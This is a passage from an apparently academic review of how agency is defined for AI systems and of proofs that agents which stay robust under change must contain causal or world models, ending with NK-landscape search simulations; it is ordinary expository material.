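Kenton and colleagues require that an agent could adapt if it were suitably informed of a change, but it can also be hard to distinguish informing a system from rebuilding it. Telling a person that the cables are crossed clearly informs them, while editing the boat program's code rebuilds it. A language model falls between these cases. Its developers have usually fixed its internal settings before anyone uses it, but a user can tell it that a "delete" command now only archives files, and the model may then use the command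 more freely. MacDermott and colleagues place language models on the Gregorian level, partly because people can teach them in this way.

### Agency by degrees

If adaptation comes in degrees, agency may too. Dung describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). One system counts as more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, so many pairs of systems can't be ranked. A language model that only produces text may be good at planning but have no efficacy, because a person has to carry out whatever it suggests.

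Of the five, only goal-directedness is a threshold for agency. A robot that picked its movements at random could start by itself and knock things over, but it wouldn't be an agent because it wouldn't be trying to do anything. The threshold is low enough that all living things meet it, since Dung follows Dennett and counts a system as goal-directed if we understand its behaviour better by ascribing goals to it.

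Higher up the same dimension, Dung distinguishes habitual from goal-directed control. A system under habitual control has learned which actions tend to bring good results in which situations, whereas a goal-directed system separately represents what each action leads to and how good that result would be, and combines them to choose. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for sugar and then stops wanting sugar. Under goal-directed control it can stop pressing at once, because it represents the sugar as the result of pressing. A rat acting from habit has only learned that pressing is good, and has to press the lever to find out that this has changed. Dung counts both kinds of control as agency, although habitual control needs only sensitivity to consequences and goal-directed control comes close to explicit causal reasoning.

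Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper they updated in July 2026, use seven capacities:

1. representing the environment, oneself and the available behaviours
2. having goals and directing resources towards them
3. assigning expected values to behaviours
4. selecting and starting a behaviour
5. planning and monitoring oneself
6. learning from the gap between what one expected and what happened
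7. doing all this more or less independently

A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any of these features. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. Chai and Railton therefore see little reason to deny that it is a limited agent. They say the same of a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and starts itself when the floor is dusty. They contrast both with systems that recognise images or predict protein structures, which people don't usually call agents because they only predict and classify.

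The sixth capacity is a form of sensitivity to consequences. The third could require a causal model or just a stored average for each behaviour. Counterfactual reasoning isn't on the list, though Chai and Railton discuss it as something sophisticated agents need. They judged language models to be fairly shallow at it, but they still treat systems built on those models as agents. One example is a system that looks up film times and reviews, considers what its user likes and buys a ticket.

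They also argue that acting is always a kind of experiment, because anyone who acts on an expectation may find that it was wrong. This bears on Felin's view that people should keep experimental decisions for themselves. The claim seems right for an agent that learns, but someone who buys a ticket and discovers that the film was bad hasn't designed an experiment, as the Wrights did with their wind tunnel.

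### Acting for reasons

Philosophers of action have mostly started from human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard theory in which an agent's mental states cause its intentional actions. In Donald Davidson's influential version, as Longin explains it, a movement is an action only if the person does it for reasons and their beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. For example, a woman acts for reasons when she opens a window because she wants fresh air and believes that opening it will let some in. But a man might want to wake his brother, believe that a loud noise would do it, and become so nervous at the thought that he drops a tray. His belief and desire cause the noise, but not in the right way, so he doesn't make it intentionally.

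This theory involves causation in two ways. First, the philosopher explains the woman's movement as caused by her mental states, though she needn't know anything about that link. Second, the woman herself must have a causal belief about what opening the window will do. Acting for reasons therefore requires some explicit grasp of what actions bring about, though not much. She doesn't need to understand air pressure or have a view about what would have happened had she opened the window yesterday.

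Longin argues that current AI does not act for reasons in Davidson's sense, because its developers supply whatever meaning its internal states have. List defines beliefs as representations of how things are and desires as representations of how things should be, and many AI systems have both by these definitions. Dung sets a stricter standard than either, requiring the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them. Whether AI acts for reasons depends mainly on which of these accounts of belief and reasons is right, and very little on whether it can reason about causes.

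The theory is too narrow as a definition of agency in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that beings incapable of intentional action still seem capable of genuine agency. Pacherie points out in *Agency* (2026) that starting from human intentional action makes it hard to explain simpler forms of agency. Longin adds that most of what people do each day is automatic, so even human behaviour often fits the theory badly.

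### Requiring counterfactuals

Moruzzi's *Climbing the Ladder* (2022) has a much stricter definition, under which an agent must be able to reason about counterfactuals, the third level of Pearl's hierarchy. Her example is Bob, who joins a basketball team to see whether playing helps him lose weight. At the third level, he asks whether he would have gained weight had he eaten less on holiday in Italy, and whether cycling would work as well as basketball. He needs a causal model to answer these questions.

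Moruzzi's main argument is that an agent must cope with situations it has never met, and that only counterfactual reasoning lets it do this without trying everything. But Bob's question about cycling is about the effect of an intervention, which belongs to the second level of Pearl's causal hierarchy. It isn't a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, because nothing has happened yet that Bob needs to imagine otherwise. Only the question about Italy requires the third level. The argument therefore supports the claim that agents need explicit causal reasoning in new situations, but not that they need counterfactuals in particular.

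The argument also seems to be about what makes an agent capable. If Bob could only learn by trying one sport after another, he'd lose weight more slowly and waste money on equipment, but he would still be trying to lose weight. A high standard makes sense for Moruzzi's question, which is how far people are handing over their own role to automated systems, but that seems a poor reason to deny that a mouse looking for cheese is an agent.

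### Comparing possible actions, and the lookup table

Adlam and colleagues set a standard between Davidson's and Moruzzi's. An agent must be able to build a world model, use it to work out the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. In their example, a person chooses between walking to campus and taking the bus. Exercise has a utility of 5 and getting wet has a utility of −10. With a 0.8 chance of rain, the expected utility of walking is 0.8 × (5 − 10) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. The person compares this with the expected utility of taking the bus and chooses the higher one.

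Their own interest is in physics. To compare actions, an agent has to run a copy of its model for each one, but quantum mechanics forbids perfect copies of an unknown quantum state. They conclude that no purely quantum system could be an agent in this sense. They don't present this as the only correct sense of agency, but chose it because it describes how people deliberate, which quantum theories of free will are meant to explain.

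This is explicit causal reasoning. One objection is that a system could store the best action for every situation in a table, look it up, and behave exactly like a deliberating agent without modelling anything.

Adlam and colleagues reply that such a table would be impossibly large in any realistic environment. Each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of entries, so 30 features would require 2³⁰, more than a billion. For a situation the table doesn't list, it can only provide a guess based on similar entries, and such guesses fail when features interact in unexpected ways. To choose well across many situations, they argue, a system must encode how each action's value depends on the circumstances, for instance that rain makes walking worse. They say such a system in effect has a world model and is modelling as it goes along.

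The first part of the reply is convincing, but the last step claims more than the argument supports. In the example, the expected utility of walking is 5 − 10p, where p is the chance of rain. If the bus is worth 0, the best policy is to walk whenever p is below 0.5. That single threshold covers every possible forecast, and someone who follows it doesn't imagine getting wet or compare walking with the bus. An observer could infer something about the effect of rain from this rule, so it reflects a causal fact in the middle, implicit sense, but it contains no explicit reasoning.

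The rule "walk below 0.5" stops being enough when the goal changes. A person who starts to care about arriving on time can't work out what to do from the rule, but could from a model of rain, buses and walking. The lookup-table argument therefore gives good grounds for thinking that a system needs more than stored answers to handle new goals and circumstances, but it doesn't show that a system with stored answers has no goal.

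Adlam and colleagues concede that outside quantum physics the distinction is a matter of degree, because even a system that models its environment relies on similarities to earlier cases. Some neural networks do little more than fit a curve to data, while others develop internal structure that works like a model, and there may be no exact boundary between the two.

### Agency relative to a frame

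Several of these verdicts changed when someone redrew the boundary of the system. Abel and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, and that a system is an agent only relative to a frame of reference. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions into four, counting the pursuit of goals and adaptation separately, and argue that each depends on a prior choice.

The observer first has to choose where to draw the boundary between a system and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what they are doing with it. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their own test depends on this choice. If their causal graph left out the cheese, the mouse would appear to want the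 right-hand square for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues imagine a man whose sprinkler has broken. He has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden.

Goals are even less constrained. We could say that a broken thermostat permanently set to 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees. A goal that ranks every outcome equally fits any behaviour. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a formal definition under which everything in its models counts as an agent, because everything can be assigned such a goal. The paper calls an agent non-trivial only if it also behaves differently in at least two settings.

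Whether a system adapts also depends on what we count as a change. The boat program adapts in one sense, because it does different things in different winds, but it always does the same thing in the same wind. A language model's policy, understood as a map from everything it reads to everything it writes, stays the same when a user explains the new "delete" command. But if we treat the explanation as new information about the world rather than as just another input, the model has adapted.

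Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and leave a formal definition of a frame, and a proof, to future work. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. A cell has a membrane whether or not anyone observes it, and some frames predict a system's behaviour far better than others. They suggest that predictive power might be a way to choose between frames. Once we've chosen a frame, an experiment can settle whether the mouse adapts.

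Their argument means that the question of whether an AI needs causal understanding to be an agent is incomplete until we say where the AI begins and ends, because moving that boundary can change whether the system understands causes as well as whether it is an agent. A thermostat together with its designers is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, and it reasons explicitly about causes because the designers do. The thermostat alone is not an agent by that definition and does not reason about causes. Someone who included the designers when judging agency but left them out when judging understanding would find an agent without causal understanding, but only because they had changed the boundary between the two judgments.

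A system can be an agent without explicit causal reasoning, even when its boundary stays fixed. The bandit program adapts to new consequences, and so does a simple training process taken together with the policy it produces, even if nothing in either system works out effects from a causal model.

### Five cases

The definitions disagree most about borderline cases. A fair comparison considers each system as it is after any design or training is complete. One borderline case is a fixed averaging rule, like the AI in Sen and Jakkaraju's simulations, which ignores the results of its choices. Another is a person who sets out for the shops on a Saturday but drives towards the office out of habit.

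A chess engine that searches ahead works out what each move would lead to and compares the results, so on the board it meets Adlam and colleagues' demanding standard with every move. The driver doesn't meet it during the wrong turn. If agency required explicit reasoning behind each act, the engine would be more of an agent than the driver. Adlam and colleagues avoid this by requiring only the ability to choose the best action, which the driver keeps even when she doesn't use it. But then a language model that can compare its options when it writes out its reasoning should also be credited with that ability when it answers without writing out its reasoning.

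Timescale also matters in the driver example. If the road to the office closed for good, she would soon stop taking it, but she might still try it on the first morning.

| | Senses and acts | Predictable from beliefs and goals | Adapts when its actions have new effects | Models and compares actions | Acts for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Barely | No | No | No |
| Fixed averaging rule | Only if its own past choices count as something it senses | No | No | No | No |
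| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | Only if it takes the rules of the game as an input | Yes, on the board | Disputed |
| Language model acting with tools | Yes | Yes | Often, if its input describes the change | Sometimes | Disputed |
| Person acting from habit | Yes | Usually, but not on that Saturday | Yes, after some delay | Able to, but not doing so | The person does, but perhaps not in this act |

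## Proofs that capable agents must contain a model of causes

Under suitable assumptions, we can prove what a system needs in order to act well, which a definition of agency doesn't tell us. Richens and Everitt proved that any system that keeps making good decisions across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must contain an implicit causal model of that environment. Later proofs cover systems whose actions affect their surroundings and systems that pursue many different goals.

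The result wasn't obvious. Researchers had already worked out which causal facts a learner needs if all its assumptions are causal. But neural networks also rely on other assumptions, such as that similar inputs should have similar outputs, and these might have been enough to cope with change without those causal facts. Richens and Everitt therefore assumed only that a system performs well, and nothing about how it works or how it learned.

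### The setting

Richens and Everitt start with a causal graph of the environment and add two nodes, one for the agent's decision and one for its reward. The agent may see some of the variables before it decides. Someone then changes the environment and tells the agent what has changed, and the agent has to decide well without practice under the new conditions.

The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. Examples are fixing the needle at "low", adding five degrees to every temperature, or turning every yes into a no. "Set the needle to match the pressure" isn't local, because the rule depends on a second variable. Changes can also be mixed, for example so that one happens with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.7.

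The proof also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the reward, just as a forecast doesn't affect the weather, and that no single policy is best under all conditions. If one were, a system could succeed by always following it, without knowing anything about its environment.

### Finding causes from a forecaster's guesses

Suppose a forecaster earns one point for correctly guessing whether there will be a storm and nothing for a wrong guess. It can't see the sky or the barometer, but we tell it how we have changed the weather, and it always makes the best possible guess. We want to learn what causes storms from its guesses alone.

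X = 1 means low pressure and Y = 1 means a storm. We first tell the forecaster that we are holding the pressure low, written do(X = 1), and it guesses that there will be a storm. From this guess we learn only that the chance of a storm is at least 0.5.

To find the exact figure, we weaken the case for a storm by a known amount. We tell the forecaster that we are holding the pressure low and that, with probability 1 − q, we will also force Y to 0, which prevents any storm. The chance of a storm is now q × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). If q is close to 1, the forecaster still guesses a storm, and if q is close to 0, it guesses no storm. Its guess flips where the two outcomes are equally likely. If that happens at q = 0.625, then

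0.625 × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

This matches the storm rate in the household's log. We then repeat the procedure with the pressure held high. The forecaster now starts by guessing no storm, so preventing storms would never change its guess. We must instead cause a storm with probability 1 − q. We can treat the barometer's needle the same way.

| What we hold fixed | First guess | What we add, with probability 1 − q | Guess flips at | Chance of a storm without the addition |
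|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure low | Storm | Prevent a storm | q = 0.625 | 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8 |
| Pressure high | No storm | Cause a storm | q = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 / 0.5 = 0 |
| Needle low | No storm | Cause a storm | q ≈ 0.714 | 1 − 0.5 / 0.714 = 0.3 |
| Needle high | No storm | Cause a storm | q ≈ 0.714 | 1 − 0.5 / 0.714 = 0.3 |

The chance of a storm depends on where we hold the pressure but not on where we hold the needle, so pressure causes storms and the needle doesn't, even though low needle readings and storms go together in the log. A forecaster that had learned only the correlation would have predicted a storm when we held the needle low, and been wrong 70% of the time.

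We can do this without changing the weather, because the forecaster's policy takes a description of the change as an input. We describe a change and read off the guess.

### The three theorems

The general proof applies this procedure to every variable. It starts with the variables that directly affect the reward and works backwards to their causes, using the probabilities it has already found. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, a post on an AI research forum, offers an intuition for why this should work. To control its reward despite disturbances, an agent must account for how the reward depends on its direct causes, then how those causes depend on their own causes, and so on.

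Theorem 1 is about an agent that decides perfectly under every mixture of local interventions. In almost all environments, its decisions determine the causal graph of everything that influences the reward, along with all the probabilities in that graph. The graph includes variables the agent never observes. The exceptions are environments with finely tuned numbers. For example, a variable might change how much the temperature varies from day to day but not its average. If the expected reward depends only on the average, that variable never changes the best decision, so nobody could detect it from the agent's choices.

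Theorem 2 allows for mistakes. Suppose the forecaster's regret can be up to 0.1 points per guess. With the pressure held low, guessing a storm earns 0.8q on average and guessing no storm earns 1 − 0.8q. The difference is below 0.1 when q is between about 0.56 and 0.69, so the forecaster could switch guesses anywhere in that range. Our estimate of the chance of a storm could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89. If the regret is at most 0.01, the estimate must lie between 0.79 and 0.81. As long as regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it.

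This error can hide weak causes. If humid air raised the chance of a storm from 0.75 to 0.8, a forecaster with a regret of up to 0.1 wouldn't reveal whether humidity mattered. But the procedure draws an arrow only when the error is too small to explain the difference, so the arrows it draws represent real causes.

Theorem 3 proves the converse, that anyone who has the causal model can work out the best policy for any such change. An approximately correct model gives a policy with little regret. Both results hold for every reward that depends on the variables in the model. The forecaster's guesses about storms therefore contain the causal information someone would need to decide when to close the shutters, although the forecaster might not be able to make that decision.

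Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which influenced the other. Even when the agent's regret could reach 30% of the difference between its two options, the procedure found the right direction of influence about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents were simple simulations that chose at random whenever both options met the regret limit, so this tested the procedure, not a trained AI system.

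### What the agent has to cope with

The theorems require extreme robustness, because the agent has to handle every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable. To find out what influences one variable, the proof fixes all the others in every possible combination. With 30 yes-or-no variables, that means 2²⁹ (about 537 million) combinations for each variable. People don't handle all such changes well, so the theorems don't show that people have complete causal models. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model, but they don't prove how much.

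*An Illustrated Summary* objects that the theorem's agent is told which intervention has taken place, whereas a real agent often has to work this out from its senses. Richens and Everitt reply that having this information only makes the task easier. An agent that can succeed without the information could also succeed with it, by ignoring it. The harder task therefore requires all the knowledge that the easier one does.

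The reply is correct, but it means that the theorem leaves out part of what a real agent must be able to do, which is to work out what has changed. This can be difficult even with a perfect causal model. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) gives the example of a fair coin that starts landing heads three quarters of the time. Someone might be turning half of its tails into heads, or they might be turning all of its tails into heads and half of its heads into tails, and either would produce the same proportion of heads.

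Ceriscioli and Mohan also describe how a system could plan without knowing what has changed. A delivery rover in a new climate, for example, could assign probabilities to the possible changes and to its own situation, and update both with each observation. They prove that this keeps the mathematical structure that standard planning methods rely on. Their planner starts with a causal model and reasons with it explicitly, so it shows one way to achieve robustness but doesn't show that every robust system works this way.

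The conclusion holds only if the agent can adapt without practice. Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who prescribes pain relief to patients with two diseases that nobody can observe directly. Whenever someone cures one of the diseases across the whole ward, the doctor tries prescriptions at random, sees which patients improve, and settles on a new policy. An observer could work out how common the two diseases are and whether one causes the other by watching only how the prescriptions change.

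But this doctor could be using only running averages, like the bandit program with the shutters. The causal information would then come from the doctor's experience after each change, and we would have no reason to think the doctor had it beforehand. The observer would be using the doctor to measure the ward. Richens and Everitt's claim that the agent must already have learned a causal model applies to agents that adapt without such practice, which they say is the case that interests them.

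A causal model can still help systems that do practise adapt faster. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compared two ways of modelling a cause and its effect. After an intervention on the cause, the model with the arrow pointing from cause to effect adapted much faster than the model with the arrow reversed. The slower model also adapts, so this result is a reason to want a causal model but doesn't prove that an agent needs one.

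### Decisions that change the environment

Richens and Everitt's proof doesn't cover decisions that affect the world the agent is acting in, though they expected that someone could extend it to them. Most of what we would call acting is of this kind. A forecaster doesn't affect the weather, but a self-driving car that changes lanes alters the traffic it then has to drive through.

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that an agent able to adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model of its environment, even when its actions affect that environment. The paper also applies this result to tasks with a series of decisions made under incomplete information, and identifies conditions under which the best policies for all the other agents around a robust agent can be worked out from that one agent.

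An earlier, shorter paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), uses the same kind of flip point in a version of the procedure for agents that always decide perfectly. In one example, the agent's decision affects a variable X, which may affect another variable Y, and the agent does well when its decision matches Y. With X held at 0, the decision flips at q = 5/7, so the chance that Y is 0 is 0.5 / (5/7) = 0.7. With X held at 1, that chance is 0.1, so X must influence Y.

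In this version, the observer has to know in advance which variables the decision directly affects, and the procedure doesn't recover how strongly the decision affects them. In the example, the observer learns how X affects Y but not how the agent's decision affects X. A complete account of what an action does would require another source for that first step.

### Many goals in one environment

Flexibility can also mean pursuing many goals in an environment that stays the same. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an intelligent system doesn't need an internal representation of the world, because it can keep checking the world directly. Since then, engineers have built AI systems that handle many tasks without an explicit world model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked whether such systems can work without any world model.

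Their environments have a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The chance of moving from one state to another depends only on the present state and the action, and doesn't change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of steps, or choices between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of operations or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The number of steps is the goal's depth, written n.

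The agent only has to succeed 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If δ = 0.5 and the best possible agent would complete a task 80% of the time, the agent must complete it at least 40% of the time.

The proof again looks for the point at which the agent's choice changes. Imagine a robot that can push a sticky door, which opens with probability P on each push. The robot must choose between two goals. It can press a green button and then try to have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or press a red button and then try for more than k. The robot can only affect the door by pushing it, so its best choice is the goal it is more likely to achieve.

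If P = 0.7, the chance that the door opens at most six times is 0.35, and the chance that it opens at most seven times is 0.62. As we raise k, a perfect robot therefore switches from red to green at k = 7, and we estimate P as 7/10. A robot with δ = 0.5 may choose an outcome that is only half as likely as the other, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8.

With many more pushes, the estimate becomes much more precise. Richens and colleagues proved that the error for any such probability P is at most

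√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, this limit on the error is about 0.32 at a depth of 11 and 0.1 at a depth of 101. So an agent that does only half as well as possible on long tasks must still contain a fairly accurate world model. But the model may leave out rare events. If P = 0.01, the limit at a depth of 101 is about 0.02, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent could meet the standard without having learned that a door jams once in a hundred pushes, even if that were the most important fact about the door.

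The formula gives no useful limit at a depth of 1. Richens and colleagues proved that short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals they must reach with their very next action, don't need a world model, so this isn't just a weakness of the formula. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to reach each target, but not how likely. Even if it always chooses perfectly, its choices are consistent with a world in which every action has the same effects, so an observer can't put any limit on an individual probability.

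The short-sighted agent's choices still reveal a little about what its actions do. If a perfect short-sighted mouse goes left to get cheese, then going left must be at least as likely to succeed as going right. That is much less information than a world model would contain. The storm forecaster also makes only one decision at a time, but its guesses reveal a causal model because it has to guess well in many altered environments, while the short-sighted agent has to choose well in only one.

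Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour and estimated the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices alone. For the agents with the most training, the average error fell from 0.066 at a depth setting of 10 to 0.034 at 50, but only to 0.031 at 600. For those with the least training, it was still 0.155 at 600. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still gave good estimates on average.

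However, these agents were built to learn a world model from their training data and plan with it. The experiment shows that an outsider can recover such a model without looking inside the agent. Only the proof supports the further claim that a system built without a world model would acquire one.

The model the proof recovers also contains less causal information than the one in Richens and Everitt's theorems. Suppose the barometer's needle and the weather both change overnight. To plan for any goal, an agent only needs to predict tomorrow's needle and weather together, given today's conditions and its action. It doesn't need to know whether one causes the other during the night, though that would matter if somebody jammed the needle. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

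### Randomness and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never chooses at random and that it can observe the whole state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions.

An observer learns less from an agent that chooses at random. If the agent tossed a coin for every choice between two goals, the observer would learn nothing, yet the agent would still succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 0.5, and his limit on the error is looser. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.25 and a depth of 101, the limit is about 0.14, compared with 0.08 for an agent that never chooses at random. The error still shrinks towards zero as the tasks get longer, so an agent can't avoid having a world model by choosing at random.

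He also found that simpler goals are enough. The robot could choose between having the door open several times in a row and having it stay shut once. If P = 0.7, a perfect robot would prefer three openings in a row to the door staying shut once (probabilities of 0.34 and 0.3), but would prefer the door staying shut once to four openings in a row (0.3 and 0.24). These two choices alone imply that P is between 0.68 and 0.72.

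The result about hidden states is less impressive than it seems, as Cifuentes himself explains. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. After pressing a button, a blindfolded robot can wander at random, because there is no time limit and it will eventually push the door as often as it needs to. It might never detect that it has completed the task. It only has to choose the right button, and for that it must have the right value of P.

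This works only because the goals refer to states that the agent can't observe. If they referred to what the agent observes, a perfect agent might not need to know the hidden environment. Cifuentes adds that penalising slow agents might make the theorem false. So although the extension to random choices strengthens the original result, the extension to hidden states shows much less about agents that have to act on limited information.

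### Two older theorems

Richens and Everitt compare their result with the causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues set out in a 2022 chapter on Pearl's three levels. The theorem is that, in almost all environments, a learner can't answer every question about interventions from observational data without further assumptions.

This is about what data can reveal and doesn't imply that agents need causal models. Good decisions usually require answers to only a few questions about interventions. For example, a household can decide well about its shutters without knowing what would happen if someone heated the sea. But Richens and Everitt showed that making good decisions under all local interventions requires enough information to answer every such question about the variables that influence the reward.

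Together, the two results limit what any system can learn from records. Suppose a program is trained on a vast file of patients' diseases and symptoms and must then diagnose patients in a hospital where conditions have changed. Like the household's log, the file doesn't show what causes what. After some changes, the best diagnosis depends on knowing that, so without further assumptions no training method can guarantee good diagnoses from the file alone. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside an ordinary learning task.

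This supports part of Felin and Holweg's argument. A system that only extrapolates patterns in observational data can't, in general, become robust to every change. But this limit comes from the data, so it applies equally to a person who has only the same data. It doesn't apply to a system that can run experiments or has some other reason to prefer one causal graph over another.

The good regulator theorem is older and better known than Richens and Everitt's proof. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published it in 1970 as *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Richens and colleagues explain that the theorem is much weaker than its title suggests. It shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way, not at random. Conant and Ashby called this fixed response a model.

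The researcher John Wentworth criticised this step in a 2021 post, *Fixing the good regulator theorem*, because the fixed response could be trivial. A household that closes its shutters every day, whatever the weather, responds to each state in a fixed way, but nobody could learn anything about the weather from watching it. The newer proofs avoid this problem by ruling out environments in which one response is always best and by showing how to calculate the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices.

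### Containing a causal model and using one

A system can contain causal information without using it to reason, as the shutter controller with the dial does. All the proofs in this section show only that an observer with the right procedure could calculate a causal model or world model from the system's policy. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense. Richens and Everitt write that robust control is impossible without "understanding", but they put the word in quotation marks and define it as having learned a causal model.

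Adlam and colleagues' objection that a lookup table would be impossibly large is plausible for a system that can pursue every possible goal up to some depth, since the number of such goals grows astronomically with depth. But the proof uses only a small family of choices between two goals for each probability. In the sticky door example, a robot could pass with a list of which button to press for each k and a fixed route back to the door. The point where the list changes from red to green would encode P, without the robot having to reason about anything.

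These choices alone don't show whether an agent is reasoning or using stored answers. One test is to change the goal without further training, since a forecaster with only stored guesses about storms wouldn't know when to close the shutters. Researchers can also alter what seems to be a model inside a neural network and see whether the network's decisions change to match.

The proofs also don't show that agency requires a causal model. They show that a system competent across a vast range of changes or goals must contain a model. A system without one will therefore fail somewhere in that range, but it could still have goals. Richens and colleagues' short-sighted agents, for example, can pursue their goals perfectly without a world model.

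A causal model isn't enough for agency either. The forecaster's guesses contain a full causal model of the weather, but the forecaster only predicts, and it might be just a table listing a guess for each change. The example also weakens Felin and Holweg's contrast between predicting and understanding causes. Correlations may be enough to predict the next entry in a log, but a person or machine needs information about causes to predict well under every local change, including changes that never occurred in the log.

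Getting that information is the harder problem. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent's knowledge of how the world works limits how general it can be. When nobody can learn this in advance, the agent has no guarantee of success on long tasks. It has to keep learning as it acts, and it can learn no faster than results arrive. The Wright brothers were in this position when they built their wind tunnel.

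## Simulations of people and AI searching together

The proofs in the previous section describe agents that choose well under a vast range of conditions. Real searchers choose well under far fewer, and management researchers often study them by simulation. The researchers invent a problem, write a rule that picks the searcher's next option, and run the program many times. Sen and Jakkaraju presented their argument that AI is an agent alongside a simulation of this kind, in which a "human" and an "AI" work together. They based the simulation on a model from evolutionary biology.

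### How interactions create local peaks

In the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced in 1989, an organism has N traits, each either present (1) or absent (0). Each trait contributes between 0 and 1 to the organism's fitness, depending on whether it and K other traits are present. The program draws these contributions at random, and fitness is their average. Management researchers use the same model for firms, with yes-or-no choices in place of traits and a payoff in place of fitness.

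*Coevolution to the Edge of Chaos* (Kauffman and Johnsen, 1991) gives an example with three traits that each affect the other two, so N = 3 and K = 2.

| Choices | Contributions | Payoff | Single changes that raise the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.47 | to 001 or 100 |
| 001 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.50 | to 011 |
| 010 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.43 | to 000, 011 or 110 |
| 011 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.53 | to 111 |
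| 100 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.83 | none |
| 101 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.40 | to 001, 100 or 111 |
| 110 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.63 | to 100 or 111 |
| 111 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.70 | none |

The simplest searcher changes one choice at a time and keeps the change if the payoff rises. From 001 it can only go to 011 and then to 111, where it stops with a payoff of 0.70. This is a local peak, meaning that any single change would lower the payoff. The best combination is 100, but the searcher can't reach it from 111 because that would take two changes.

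Interactions between the choices cause the trap. At 111, switching the third choice to 0 raises that choice's own contribution from 0.5 to 0.6, but it lowers the other two, from 0.7 to 0.6 and from 0.9 to 0.7. If K were 0, the same setting of each choice would be better whatever the others were, and a searcher could climb from anywhere to the single best combination. At the other extreme, where every choice depends on every other, Kauffman and Johnsen put the number of local peaks at around 2ᴺ/(N + 1). With ten choices, that's about 93 peaks, and a searcher typically gets stuck after two or three steps. *Patterned Interactions in Complex Systems* confirms that, for any given pattern, adding interactions adds local peaks.

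*Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (Levinthal, 1997) applied this to organisations. Where there are many peaks, a firm's initial form affects its form long afterwards, because the starting point influences which peak it finds. Firms whose parts depend heavily on one another fail more often when their environment changes.

### Search with a crude mental model

The searcher that changes one thing at a time is sensitive to consequences, since it would make different choices if the payoffs were different. But it has no information about an option until it tries it, and for a firm a trial might mean opening a factory.

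Gavetti and Levinthal (2000), in *Looking forward and looking backward*, simulated searchers that also have a mental model of the consequences of their actions. The model was deliberately crude, with far fewer dimensions than the landscape it represented. It was still a powerful guide to the early search and usefully narrowed the later trial and error.

The three-choice landscape shows how this can happen. Averaged over the other two choices, the payoff is 0.48 when the first choice is 0 and 0.64 when it is 1. A searcher that knows only these averages sets the first choice to 1, picks the other two at random, and then tries single changes in a random order, keeping those that help. It ends at the best combination 46% of the time, compared with 33% for a searcher that starts at random. It still ends at the lower peak more often than not, because the averages don't show how much the payoff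 depends on the other two choices.

This is a modest kind of explicit causal reasoning, since the searcher uses a model to work out what a choice would do before making it. Gavetti and Levinthal also found that switching to a different mental model can itself be a way of adapting, because it draws the searcher's attention to other parts of the environment. But the searcher may lose know-how built up under the old model.

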